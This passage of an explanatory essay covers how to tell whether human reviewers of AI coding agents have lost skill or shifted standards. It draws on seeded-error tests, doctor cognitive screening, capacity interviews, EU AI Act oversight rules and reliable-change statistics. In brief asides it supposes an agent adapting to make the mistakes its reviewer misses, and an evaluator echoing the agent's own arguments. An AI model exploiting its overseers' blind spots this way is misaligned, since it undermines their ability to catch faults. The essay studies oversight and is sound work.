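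Hannesdottir and Morris concluded that the first two methods measure lasting self-knowledge, while the third measures the ability to judge a performance as it happens. A patient could therefore admit to doing badly on a test and insist the next day that his memory is fine. But brain scans in the 2018 study suggest that the causes overlap. Greater unawareness was associated with more shrinkage in the medial temporal lobe, an area important for memory, whichever method the researchers used. Several of these associations were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

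An employer should therefore not expect a colleague's report on a reviewer to match her test results. If the colleague calls her careful and she misses half the planted mistakes, the report and the test may both be accurate, because a careful person can still lose skill.

### Cognitive screening of older doctors

Some hospitals test whether their older doctors are still fit to practice. KFF Health News' *When the Doctor Needs a Checkup* describes a 78-year-old cancer surgeon whose colleagues noticed that he hesitated during operations and needed prompting to begin the next step. The chief of surgery would not approve his credentials without an evaluation, which found mild cognitive impairment. He stopped operating but continued to see patients in the clinic.

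In that case colleagues raised concerns, but often nobody does. Thomas Gallagher, a doctor and bioethicist at the University of Washington, told KFF Health News that voluntary testing and reports from colleagues both work badly. Doctors hesitate to report one another, and those in decline may be the last to notice it. Rocco Orlando of Hartford HealthCare, a hospital group in Connecticut, said doctors often insist they will know when to stop, but this turns out not to be true.

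Yale New Haven Hospital, also in Connecticut, required cognitive screening for clinicians aged 70 or over who wanted to renew their right to practise there. *Cognitive testing of older clinicians prior to recredentialing* (Cooney and Balcezak, 2020) covers the first 141 clinicians screened. According to HealthLeaders, 81 had normal results and would be tested again after two years, while 34 scored slightly low and would be tested again after one. Another 18 (12.7%) had deficits likely to prevent them from practising independently. The Hospitalist reported that six of these retired and 12 agreed to work under close supervision.

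Nobody seems to have asked those 18 clinicians to predict their results, so the programme did not measure unawareness. All of them had applied to keep practising, which suggests many thought they were fit. But some may have applied out of routine, and others may have known about their decline and hoped nobody would notice.

Other programmes had different results. Hartford HealthCare found some degree of cognitive impairment in 14.4% of 160 practitioners aged 70 or over. The University of Virginia's health system has screened about 200 since 2011, and the results significantly changed a doctor's practice in only four cases. Perhaps its doctors were healthier, or it was slower to restrict them. Cognitive tests have norms for healthy people of a given age, but no agreed score below which a surgeon should stop operating.

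In 2020 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US laws against workplace discrimination, sued the Yale hospital for age and disability discrimination. Employers may use an age limit if they can show that it is reasonably necessary for safety in the job, and may require medical examinations only if these are job-related and a business necessity. Employment Practices Solutions' *EEOC Lawsuit Against Yale for Age Discrimination Will Proceed* (2026) reports that both sides accept age as the best single indicator of cognitive decline. They disagree about whether the tests are vital to patients' safety and whether the tests are too broad. The hospital argued that assessing older doctors individually would be impossible or highly impractical. In October 2026 the court declined to rule for either side without a trial.

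The hospital may struggle to prove that the screening helps. According to Bloomberg Law's *Yale Lacks Proof Testing Older Doctors Aided Safety, EEOC Says* (2022), the EEOC told the court that the hospital had admitted to having no evidence that the policy made patients safer. Finding impaired doctors doesn't necessarily prevent harm, since some of them might have retired soon anyway or made no serious mistakes. The suit has also discouraged other hospitals, and Hartford HealthCare was among those that paused or ended their programmes.

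An employer of AI evaluators could avoid part of this dispute by testing everyone who reviews the agent's work, whatever their age. KFF Health News points out that screening every doctor would be inefficient, because few in their forties would fail. Reviewers of any age can lose skill by relying on an agent, so testing all of them would waste less effort than screening all doctors. The employer could also test reviewing itself, which would be easier to defend as job-related than a memory test. To show that the tests made its products safer, it would need to compare tested teams with untested ones.

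### Self-estimates when people work with AI

Experiments on how well people judge their own performance when they use AI have given conflicting results. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, with 246 and 452 participants, that used logical reasoning questions like those in the US law-school admission test. In the first, people who could use a language model scored about 3 points above the norm for such questions but overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

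People often overestimate themselves without AI too, so the model may not have caused the 4-point overestimate. The pattern of errors is more informative, because the weakest performers usually overestimate themselves the most, but this difference shrank or disappeared among people who used the model. Koch suggests that these users judged themselves by the quality of the output, which was high for everyone. If the same happens at work, a strong reviewer could be as wrong about her own contribution as a weak one.

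In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) found no such overestimate. In August 2026 they had 704 people practise ten fraction problems, predict how many of six further problems they would solve, and then try those six without AI. One group practised alone. Four groups practised with an AI assistant, and three of these also received feedback on how they used it, points for doing more of the work themselves, or both.

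All five groups did better than they had predicted. People who had practised alone underestimated their score by 0.93 problems on average, and those who had only the assistant by 0.53. The differences between the five groups were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.219), so the experiment gives no clear evidence that AI changed the accuracy of people's predictions, though it could have missed a small effect. People also tended to be more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, to a similar degree in every group.

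The two results are compatible because participants in the reasoning experiments estimated a score they had achieved with AI, while those doing fractions predicted what they could do without it. Maier and colleagues also showed participants the correct solution after every practice problem, so everyone had recent evidence of their own ability. Fewer than 40% of those who had only the assistant ever asked it for a complete answer, so most had done much of the practice themselves. The assistant-only group scored 62% on the final test, against 65% for people who had practised alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

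People may judge their own ability less accurately after longer use with less feedback. Both papers cite a field experiment with nearly a thousand students, in which those who had practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot later scored 17% lower than a control group on an exam taken without it. They did not recognise that their performance had suffered.

People may also misjudge how much they rely on AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares two groups of participants. One group said whether they would rather do each of several simple tasks alone or with AI, and chose AI for 33% of them. The other group did such tasks and used AI for 47%. On the easier tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, the first group chose AI for 20% and the second used it for 38%. Because the groups were different people, this does not show that any individual was mistaken. The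 first group also stated preferences, which are not quite the same as predictions.

In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues found that people expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5. Their predictions of how long they would take alone were fairly accurate, at 99 seconds against an actual 94. Using AI did not correct their overestimate of the time it saved. In a third experiment, people who had to use AI for their first two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the later ones, compared with 27.7% for people who had started alone. Those who had started with AI were also less likely to think they would have been faster alone.

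None of these experiments followed professionals for a year, so they don't show whether the code reviewer would overestimate or underestimate herself. Even an underestimate would not prove that she had noticed a loss of skill. If she caught 16 of 20 planted mistakes last year and 12 this year, and guessed 14 both times, she went from underestimating to overestimating herself without changing her opinion. An employer should therefore check whether her estimate falls when her score does.

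### Planted mistakes and work without AI

A seeded error is a known mistake placed in material under review to measure how often reviewers catch mistakes. Airport security software does this by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. Mitchell and colleagues list seeded errors, which they call canaries, among ways to support people who oversee AI agents. If a reviewer misses the errors, the employer could give her a break, move her to other work for a while or retrain her.

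The inventory also contains less direct measures. An employer could check whether reviewers spend less time on each piece of work while approving just as much, or whether they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. It could also track whether the agent's writing becomes more confident and easier to skim as its reviewers tire. These records are easy to collect, but they are weaker evidence than missed seeded errors, since a reviewer may also get faster as she gets better at the job.

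Regular practice without AI also helps, because it both preserves skill and reveals its loss. The reviewer could write code unaided for one day every two weeks, predict beforehand how much of it would pass a set of hidden tests, and compare the prediction with the result. Clinics similarly learned about deskilling by recording what endoscopists found without the software. Unaided practice should also include reviewing, since she might still write code well but have stopped reading other people's code closely.

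The inventory is a set of proposals that Mitchell and colleagues did not test. But there is plenty to measure, since participants in both experiments described earlier let through most of the planted faults, which were hidden defects in one and dangerous commands in the other.

Maier and colleagues tested a related measure. After each practice problem, some participants read a short note on how they had used the assistant and what this meant for their practice. These notes roughly halved the odds that participants would ask for a complete answer and improved their scores on the final test, but did not make their predictions more accurate. The points system did not significantly affect requests for complete answers or test scores. A weekly note on how often the reviewer had approved code without running it might therefore change her habits, even if she learned little about her own ability.

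### Telling the three histories apart

Seeded errors make it possible to estimate how many faulty pieces the reviewer approves, which her record doesn't show. If she notices *f* real faulty pieces and catches a share *c* of the seeded ones, there were probably about *f*/*c* real faulty pieces in total. This estimate assumes that the seeded errors are as hard to find as the real ones. The table applies it to the three invented histories, in which she sends back 6 pieces per 100 this year.

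| | Seeded errors she notices | Seeded errors she sends back | Real faulty pieces she notices | Estimated real faulty pieces | Estimated faulty pieces she approves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better output | 75% | 75% | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Weaker skill | 30% | 30% | 6 | 20 | 14 |
| Changed standard | 75% | 30% | 15 | 20 | 14 |

The employer needs to know what she noticed, as well as what she sent back, to recognise that her standard has changed. It could ask her to list every fault she sees, including those she would accept.

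The employer should also count how many sound pieces of work the reviewer rejects. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every seeded error, and one made more suspicious by the test may seem more skilled than she is.

### How many seeded errors it takes

A few seeded errors are enough to reveal a collapse in skill, but not a moderate decline. Suppose the employer wants to detect a fall in the reviewer's catch rate from 80% to 70%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. The number of seeded errors it needs in each period is

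*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² = 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01 ≈ 290

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The next bracket reflects how much the two catch rates vary by luck. The size of the fall is squared, so detecting a fall half as large takes almost four times as many errors.

| Fall in catch rate | Seeded errors needed in each period |
| --- | --- |
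| 80% to 75% | about 1,090 |
| 80% to 70% | about 290 |
| 80% to 60% | about 80 |
| 80% to 50% | about 36 |

If the reviewer reads 20 pieces of code a day and one of them contains a seeded error, collecting 290 results takes more than a working year, and the employer needs that many in both periods. With only 20 seeded errors per period, the employer would detect a real fall from 80% to 70% about one time in ten, so a good result on a short test is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

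If ten reviewers supplied 29 results each, the employer could detect a change in the team's average but would learn little about any one reviewer. The formula also assumes that the results are independent. A reviewer who has stopped checking for a certain kind of fault will miss several seeded errors for the same reason, so the employer may need more seeded errors than the formula gives.

The errors must be equally difficult in both periods. The safest approach is to prepare about 580 errors before introducing the agent and randomly assign half to each period. But by the second period the agent may write in a different style, and the old errors could look out of place.

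### Where the tests fail

If the employer's seeded errors are all swapped variables or missing checks, a reviewer will soon learn to look for those and catch them even when she has stopped reading the rest. The employer could ask reviewers after each session to guess which faults were seeded. If they guess better than chance, the seeded errors are too easy to tell from real ones. Even perfectly disguised errors may keep reviewers more alert than usual, because they know that some are there. This is good for the product, but it makes the measured catch rate higher than the rate when nothing is seeded.

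A more serious problem is that seeded errors may be easier to find than the agent's own, because people can only seed the kinds of fault they already know about. In the table above, a reviewer who noticed 75% of seeded errors and 6 real faulty pieces seemed to have missed only 2 real ones. If the real ones were subtler and she noticed only 30% of them, she missed 14. An agent that learns from her approvals could widen this difference by making fewer of the mistakes she catches and more of those she misses, while her score on the old seeded errors stayed the same. The employer should keep adding new seeded errors based on faults that reached customers, although this makes it harder to compare one year with the next.

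The employer must also make sure that a seeded error never reaches the product. An automatic block can stop the code from being released if the reviewer approves it. Someone should tell her afterwards what she missed, which gives her feedback that ordinary reviewing often lacks.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer may later use the data to judge their performance. They also mention Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. A reviewer whose bonus depended on finding seeded errors would have a reason to hunt for them and neglect the real ones. People may also avoid a test they fear, and a substantial number of doctors retire rather than face theirs. Gallagher and his co-authors recommend confidential results and a right of appeal, and reviewers would need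 the same protections. An employer mainly interested in its process could look only at team results and let each reviewer see her own.

Seeded errors also require a known right answer, which value judgments often lack. A company can still seed a plan that breaks one of its written rules and see whether evaluators object. Evaluators who object know the rule and can spot a violation, but they may still have become too willing to accept risks that no rule covers.

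## Structured interviews about the capacity to decide

A patient's choice between risky surgery and a few quieter months can't be checked against a correct answer, and neither can many decisions about AI systems. Doctors who doubt such a patient's judgment therefore use a structured interview about decision-making capacity to ask how the patient reached the choice, rather than judging the choice itself. An employer could ask an evaluator similar questions before she decides whether an AI system is ready for release.

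### The four abilities

Most capacity interviews follow a model by the psychologist Thomas Grisso and the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* (Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen, 2013) describes the four abilities the model requires of patients: understanding the relevant information, appreciating what it means for their own situation, reasoning with it by weighing the options, and expressing a choice. Each ability comes in degrees, but the final judgment is yes or no, because either the patient or someone else must make the decision. A serious lack of any one ability can be enough for a finding of incapacity.

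Patients lack appreciation if a cognitive deficit or an emotional state keeps them from accepting that the illness, or the likely result of treatment, is relevant to them, even if they understand the facts. Hindmarch and colleagues retell the case of John Smith, who had severe depression and a treatable form of respiratory failure. He refused treatment for his breathing and died, and nobody had tried to treat the depression. Leeman, who discussed the case in 1999, argued that the assessor has to find out whether such a patient has considered what going without treatment would mean for him personally, as well as whether he can repeat what will happen.

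### What happens in the interview

Many clinicians and researchers use a capacity interview called the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, or MacCAT-T, which takes 15 to 20 minutes. The interviewer describes the patient's own illness and the proposed treatment, checks what the patient has understood, and can explain again anything he has misunderstood. The interviewer also asks whether the patient thinks the information applies to him, how he compares the options and what he chooses. Each answer scores 2 if adequate, 1 if partly adequate and 0 if inadequate.

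In *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease*, Kato, Matsuoka and colleagues (2021) used the interview with 76 patients who were about to decide whether to take a dementia drug. The retired teacher might face the same choice. He might explain correctly that Alzheimer's disease gradually destroys memory, that the tablets may slow this down and that they can cause nausea, but say that he doesn't have the disease and that his memory is just a bit worse, like everyone's at his age. He would then refuse the tablets because he believes they could only upset his stomach.

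| Ability | Scale | What earns points | Teacher (invented) | Average of the 76 patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding | 0–6 | Describing the illness, the treatment, and its benefits and risks | 6 | 3.5 |
| Appreciation | 0–4 | Accepting that he has the illness and that treatment might help him | 0 | 2.7 |
| Reasoning | 0–8 | Comparing options, foreseeing effects on daily life, choosing consistently | 8 | 3.7 |
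| Expressing a choice | 0–2 | Stating a clear choice | 2 | 1.8 |

The teacher reasons well from a false premise. His scores would add up to 16 out of 20, and anyone who saw only that good total would miss the one ability he lacks. The MacCAT-T avoids this mistake by having no total score. It also has no cut-off for incapacity. The clinician has to judge capacity from the four scores and other clinical information.

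The real patients instead struggled to compare the options, scoring only 0.7 out of 2 on average, although almost all could state a clear choice. An interviewer can therefore learn little about a patient's reasoning from a clear choice alone. Patients with more severe dementia understood less, but their appreciation scores were not clearly related to severity.

### Reliability and accuracy

Different raters give very similar scores. In *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment* (Bilanakis, Vratsista and colleagues, 2013), three psychiatrists each scored the same interviews with 39 psychiatric inpatients. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.96 for expressing a choice and 0.98 to 1 for the other abilities. However, one psychiatrist conducted each interview and the other two scored a recording of it, so the study doesn't show that each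 of them would have drawn the same answers from the patient. A review of several capacity instruments, which Bilanakis and colleagues cite, found a median kappa of 0.81. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is again perfect.

This consistency takes preparation. Kato and colleagues' psychologists practised on nine patients, compared their scores and wrote a scoring manual before they began. Even then, raters could agree perfectly on the wrong score if they share a mistaken idea of good reasoning. Hewins, Zienius and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Brain Tumours upon Medical Decision-Making Capacity*, note that there is no gold standard for assessing capacity and that even the best instruments depend on the clinician's subjective appraisal.

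Structured interviews find impairments that doctors otherwise miss. In a study that Hewins and colleagues review, an assessor trained in both neurology and law used the MacCAT-T to interview 100 patients with suspected brain tumours. Twenty-five lacked the capacity to consent to surgery, and the surgical team had missed almost half of them.

In depression, too, the results seem to depend on the method. Physicians who relied on their own impressions considered only one of 35 inpatients with depression unable to consent to drug treatment. Researchers who based their judgment on the MacCAT-T found that 31% of 67 inpatients with depression lacked capacity. The second group of patients may have been more ill, so the method may not explain the whole difference. Unaided doctors do not always judge so few patients incapable. In another study, they considered 21 of 96 patients referred for electroconvulsive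 therapy unable to consent.

Quick tests can show who needs the full interview. In the brain tumour study, the researchers asked patients to name as many animals as they could in a minute and to learn a short name and address. Together, the two tests flagged every patient who lacked capacity, but a third of the patients flagged had capacity. An employer could likewise treat missed seeded errors as a reason to talk to the reviewer, not as proof that her judgment is impaired.

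### Which patients lack capacity

Bilanakis and colleagues cite one study in which as many as 60% of psychiatric inpatients lacked capacity, and another in which only 38% of older psychiatric inpatients had it. But these people were ill enough to be in hospital, and a diagnosis alone is weak evidence of whether someone has capacity. *Capacity to Consent in Healthcare* (Morena, Lippi and colleagues, 2024) pooled six studies that compared people with bipolar disorder and people with schizophrenia or related disorders. The bipolar group did slightly better on appreciation, but the groups did not differ significantly on the other three abilities. Among patients in remission, they did not differ significantly on any of the four. A review of earlier reviews concluded that most people with serious mental illness can make appropriate decisions about their own care.

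Illnesses also differ in which ability they affect. The table gives the share of patients impaired in each of three abilities, from studies reviewed by Hewins and colleagues and by Hindmarch and colleagues.

| | Understanding | Reasoning | Appreciation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer that has spread to the brain | 46% | 39% | 17% |
| Malignant glioma, a cancer that begins in the brain | 54% | 35% | 23% |
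| Depression | 5% | 8% | 12% |

The studies used different tests and thresholds, so only the order within each row is informative. Patients with brain tumours had impaired understanding most often and impaired appreciation least often, while patients with depression showed the reverse. An evaluator whose standards have slipped would probably resemble the patients with depression more, since she can still follow the evidence.

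Scores also depend on how difficult the information is. In *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer*, Sommerlatte, Schneider and colleagues (2026) interviewed 56 people with cancer of the lung, oesophagus or liver. The patients averaged 3.3 out of 6 for understanding, slightly less than the patients with Alzheimer's disease in the Japanese study, and many didn't know whether their cancer was curable. Their lower average is weak evidence that they were more cognitively impaired than the Alzheimer's patients, because they had complicated and frightening news to absorb and their doctors may not have explained it well. If an evaluator scores badly on understanding, her employer should first check whether the test report was readable.

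### What the law presumes

Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, everyone must be assumed to have capacity until someone establishes that they lack it. Before treating a person as unable to decide, others must take all practicable steps to help them do so. They may not conclude that a person lacks capacity merely because the person makes an unwise decision.

Section 2 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* defines a lack of capacity as being unable to make a decision about a particular matter at a particular time because of an impairment of the mind or brain, or a disturbance in how it works. The person's age or appearance alone is not enough to establish it. According to the government's *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes*, people can lack capacity for one matter and have it for another, and can lose it for a time and regain it. The teacher may be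 unable to decide about the tablets but able to decide whether to have a bad tooth pulled, because he knows that the tooth hurts.

The test in section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* resembles Grisso and Appelbaum's model. People lack capacity if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. Retaining it for a short time can be enough. The Act does not list appreciation separately, but the teacher could hardly weigh information he believes is about somebody else.

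An employer could adopt most of these principles. It could presume that an evaluator's judgment is sound, and help her with clearer evidence or more time before doubting it. If it found a weakness, it would limit the finding to the kind of decision it had examined, since someone who has become careless about security may still judge a user interface well. The legal definition does not apply, because a year of work with an AI agent is not an impairment of the mind or brain. An evaluator who did badly in the interview would not lose any legal capacity, and at most a colleague would make that one decision instead.

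### Whether "lack of insight" just means disagreement

Insight includes recognising the need for treatment, so a patient who rejects his doctor's recommendation shows less insight than one who accepts it, whatever his reasons. Critics object that this reasoning can become circular, because the doctor treats the disagreement as a symptom of the illness and then cites the illness as a reason to disregard the disagreement.

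Some findings fit this criticism. Bilanakis and colleagues cite evidence that insight separates psychiatric inpatients with capacity from those without it better than any other clinical feature studied. In the study of electroconvulsive therapy, the best predictor of the physicians' judgment was whether the patient could name possible benefits of the treatment. These findings may mean that people need insight to decide soundly about treatment, or that doctors are slow to recognize capacity in patients who see no merit in their advice.

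An interviewer can test appreciation without requiring the patient to agree with the doctor. A patient who accepts that he is ill and that the drug might help still passes if he refuses it because he would rather have the symptoms than the side effects. Under Grisso and Appelbaum's definition, doubting the diagnosis counts as a failure only if the doubt comes from a cognitive deficit or an emotional state. A patient who doubts it because a second doctor disagreed with the first does not fail for that reason.

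Halpern, whose work Hindmarch and colleagues discuss, suggests how to tell the difference. People who appreciate their situation respond to evidence as they think through the alternatives. People with a fixed emotional belief may seem to deliberate, but nothing changes the belief. The interviewer can therefore ask what would change the patient's mind. If the teacher says that a second memory test would convince him, does badly on it and then finds a new excuse for every result, the doctor has some evidence, beyond the disagreement itself, that the teacher's belief is fixed.

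Insight was also a poor test of capacity in practice among 64 psychiatric inpatients without psychosis, most of whom had depression. Some other patients deny being ill but accept treatment, and Bilanakis and colleagues warn that they may not have been capable of that decision. Doctors have little reason to question a patient who agrees, so a hospital that assesses only patients who refuse will miss those who accept without being capable of deciding.

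I find the reply convincing for most cases, but it leaves the interviewer to decide what counts as a good reason.

 It works best where the facts are well established, as they usually are for a diagnosis based on scans and test norms.

### Evaluators who change their minds

An employer could reason in the same circular way. Once it knows that working with an AI agent can shift people's standards, it could dismiss reviewers who have come to like the agent as being under its influence, and those who have become stricter as resentful of being replaced. It would reject a better standard if it treated the reviewer's new indifference to long code comments as a symptom.

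The accusation can also be misused, because a manager in a hurry to release a product has a motive to question only the evaluators who object. Interviews should therefore include both evaluators who approve and those who refuse, or a random selection of the two groups. Anyone who doubts an evaluator's change of mind should have to show what is wrong with it.

It is reasonable to ask the evaluator to explain the change. Others can examine a reason like "I checked forty of its database changes by hand and found nothing wrong", but not one like "It just feels more reliable now", although the feeling may be correct.

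### An interview before a release decision

Consider an evaluator at an AI developer who must recommend whether to release a new version of a coding agent. She has used the previous version every day for a year. In 1,000 test runs, the new version deleted files it should have left alone in four, and an automatic monitor noticed three of the four. An interviewer who has not worked with the agent could ask her these questions:

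| Ability | Sample question | Answer that would cause concern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding | "What went wrong in the four runs, and what did the monitor miss?" | She remembers only that the tests went well |
| Appreciation | "Daily users of the last version missed more planted mistakes than newcomers did. Could that apply to you?" | "That only happens to careless people" |
| Reasoning | "What would follow if we released it now, released it to a few customers, or waited a month?" | She has thought only about releasing it now |
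| Expressing a choice | "What do you recommend?" | Her answer changes the next day without any new information |

The appreciation question is the hardest to ask fairly. The evaluator doesn't have to agree that her judgment has slipped. She might say she took the possibility seriously, had a newcomer read the four records first, and found that the newcomer agreed with her. If her own score on planted mistakes has not fallen, she has good reason to think the finding doesn't apply to her. The teacher's doctor can show him his own test results, but her interviewer may have only an average for other people. In that case, her answer would show whether she has considered the possibility, but not whether her judgment has slipped.

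Questions about appreciation should also cover the product, because an evaluator can know the failure rate and still think of failures as something that happens only in tests. The interviewer could ask what the rate would mean for customers. If customers ran the agent 100,000 times a day, it would wrongly delete files in about 400 of those runs, and the monitor would miss about 100 of these.

The evaluator should answer the interviewer's questions without help from an AI system, and someone other than the agent should write the summary of the evidence. Otherwise she could score well by repeating the agent's arguments. The interviewer could also ask which of her reasons she had before she read the agent's account of its work.

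In its guide *Mental Capacity Act*, the British social-care organisation SCIE advises that more serious decisions need more formal assessments of capacity. By that rule, a 20-minute interview suits a release decision but not each of the 20 pieces of code a reviewer reads in a day. Morena and colleagues write that medical procedures requiring consent over a long period call for repeated assessments, so an evaluator who did well in January should have another interview before a release in June.

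Anxiety may affect the result. In the Japanese study, patients with anxiety averaged 1.9 out of 4 for appreciation, and those without it averaged 2.9. However, Sommerlatte and colleagues found no link between anxiety and MacCAT-T scores in cancer patients. An evaluator who fears for her job may also do worse in the interview.

Gaube and colleagues point out that overseers need both the understanding to recognise when they should act and the control to do it. The interview tests only the understanding, so an evaluator who does well may still be unable to prevent harm, for example if her manager can ignore her recommendation.

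### Awareness of automation bias in European law

The EU AI Act already contains a requirement close to the appreciation question. Its rules on human oversight, whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, require providers of high-risk AI systems to enable overseers "to remain aware" of their own possible automation bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They fear that providers will treat the requirement as a duty to print a notice. An overseer who reads the notice will understand that automation bias exists, but she may not appreciate that she is prone to it. In the autocomplete experiments, warnings did not reduce the influence of slanted suggestions. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the measures have to work because Article 14 demands effective oversight. The Act mentions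 automation bias only among the providers' obligations, but they argue that the organisations that use the system share the duty because those organisations control training and workload.

The requirement is hard to enforce because awareness is an inner state. Courts can establish inner states, as they do with criminal intent, but a single decision will rarely show that automation bias was at work, and often nobody knows what an unbiased overseer would have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of software that chooses job applicants for interviews. Its provider counts the result as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The software picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the threshold. The overseer may still consider the selection fair, and there is no agreed answer to check her decision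 against.

Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine records such as how quickly an overseer approved each case. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the challenge of defining when overseers recognise automation bias. Notes from interviews like the one above would give experts more to examine, but the notes would be evidence of awareness, not of good judgment, since a person can sincerely admit to a bias and still have it.

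Article 14 does not apply yet. The EU amended the AI Act in a regulation published in July 2026, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems in listed areas of use will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. One reason for the postponement was the delay in technical standards. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management.

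Even then, Article 14 will apply to the oversight of systems in use, not to a developer's decision to release one. The listed areas include education, asylum and criminal proceedings, so an ordinary coding agent would probably fall outside them. The code reviewer's employer would have to adopt such a requirement voluntarily.

### Passing with a changed standard

The evaluator may once have thought that a coding agent should wrongly delete files in no more than one run in 1,000. After a year of small mishaps that she could easily repair, she tolerates ten. The new version wrongly deletes files in four, so she approves it, though she would have refused it last year. In both years she understands the results, knows that customers could lose files, compares the options and chooses in line with her limit, so she would score 6, 4, 8 and 2 both times.

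The reasoning questions test whether her choice follows from her own reasons, and it does. The appreciation question doesn't expose the change either, because she can sincerely answer that she has considered whether the agent influenced her and that ten now seems a realistic limit.

Psychiatrists encounter this difficulty in patients with depression. Appelbaum and Roth, whom Hindmarch and colleagues quote, wrote that a depressed patient can often give "rational" explanations for a choice. Elliott argued in 1997 that some depressed people understand the risks of taking part in research and appreciate that these apply to them, but no longer care. He therefore wanted capacity to require a minimal concern for one's own welfare and a decision that reflects the person's true self.

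To apply that second requirement, an assessor has to know what the person was like before. A psychiatrist can ask the family, or treat the depression and then ask the patient again. Bilanakis and colleagues cite a British study in which most psychiatric patients who regained capacity approved of their treatment in retrospect, even if it had gone against their wishes. The evaluator, however, has no illness to recover from and may defend her new limit for the rest of her career. She may be right, if the deleted files are easy to restore. But an interviewer can tell that the limit has moved only if someone recorded what it was a year ago.

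## Detecting shifted standards by rating the same items again

The simplest way to record a reviewer's standard is to keep her ratings. If the code reviewer rated fifty pieces of code before the agent arrived, her employer can have her rate the same fifty today and compare. Since the code is the same, a higher rating must come from the reviewer. An unchanged item that a person rates again at intervals to reveal drift is called a reference item. People rarely rate anything exactly the same way twice, so the employer also has to know how large a difference indicates a real change rather than ordinary variation. Doctors face the same question whenever they repeat a memory test.

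### Repeated tests in medicine

Suppose the retired teacher scored 9 on a memory test last year and 8 this year. His memory may have got worse, or he may have slept badly. Clinicians use the reliable change index to decide whether such a difference is more than noise. It divides the change in a person's score by the amount of change that measurement error typically produces. Murray, Vollmer and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing individual-level change in dementia research*, illustrate it with a test that has a standard deviation of 2 and a reliability of 0.90, where 1 would mean perfectly repeatable scores. The calculation has three steps:

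Error in one score = 2 × √(1 − 0.90) ≈ 0.63

Error in the difference between two scores = √2 × 0.63 ≈ 0.89

Smallest reliable change = 1.96 × 0.89 ≈ 1.75

The √2 accounts for error in both scores, and the 1.96 again reflects a 5% risk of a false alarm. (Murray and colleagues round at each step and get 1.66.) The teacher's drop of 1 point is too small to count as a real change.

However, most people do better on a test the second time, which psychologists call a practice effect. If healthy people gain 2 points on average when they repeat this test, the teacher should have scored 11. His corrected change is (8 − 9) − 2 = −3, which is a reliable decline. Clinical researchers make this correction routinely. *Long‐term memory trajectories in seizure‐free patients following epilepsy surgery for hippocampal sclerosis* subtracted the average change in a comparison group of similar age, and used 1.645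 instead of 1.96, which accepts a 10% risk of a false alarm. A missing practice effect can also be a warning, because *Beyond retest gains* reports that people who improve less than usual on a repeated test tend to have poorer cognition and a higher risk of later decline.

Murray and colleagues report that giving people a different version of the test reduces practice effects but does not eliminate them, partly because people have learned how to approach the test. *Practice effects persist over two decades of cognitive testing* points out that people are unlikely to remember a string of digits from years ago, but they may be less anxious and may have found a good strategy. Even people with severe memory impairment can benefit from practice.

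The comparison group also has to take the test about as often as the patients do. *Avoid or Embrace?* compared participants in an Alzheimer's prevention trial with matched people in an observational study, where testing is typically less frequent. On some tests the trial participants had larger practice gains, so a correction based on the observational study would have been too small.

Sometimes no group is stable enough to serve as a comparison, because everyone of that age is declining. *Practice Effects in Mild Cognitive Impairment Increase Reversion Rates and Delay Detection* describes a solution called replacement participants. When the original participants return, researchers also test new people of the same age and background who have never taken the test. Suppose the returning participants have fallen from 10 points to 9, and the newcomers score 7. Practice was then worth 2 points,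 and the real decline was 3. (The researchers also have to allow for participants who dropped out.)

When clinicians test many people, some will cross the threshold for a reliable change by chance. *Cognitive Outcomes After Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation for the Treatment of Late-Life Depression* tested about 150 patients on several measures. On most of them, the share of patients with a reliable change was no higher than chance would produce. The exception was learning a list of words, on which 20% reliably improved. An employer who tested 100 evaluators, with a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, should likewise expect about five false alarms if nobody had changed.

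### Why more raters cannot reveal a shared drift

Evaluators usually rate new output, which is different every time. A simple model shows what such ratings can and cannot reveal:

score = quality of the system + severity of the rater + noise

Severity is how far a rater's scores usually lie above or below a common scale, so a strict rater has negative severity. Noise is everything else, such as one piece of code being harder to read than another.

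Suppose the reviewer and a stricter colleague each rate a large sample of the agent's code in January and again in July, so that the noise averages out. These are their invented average scores:

| | January | July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer | 5 | 6 |
| Colleague | 3 | 4 |

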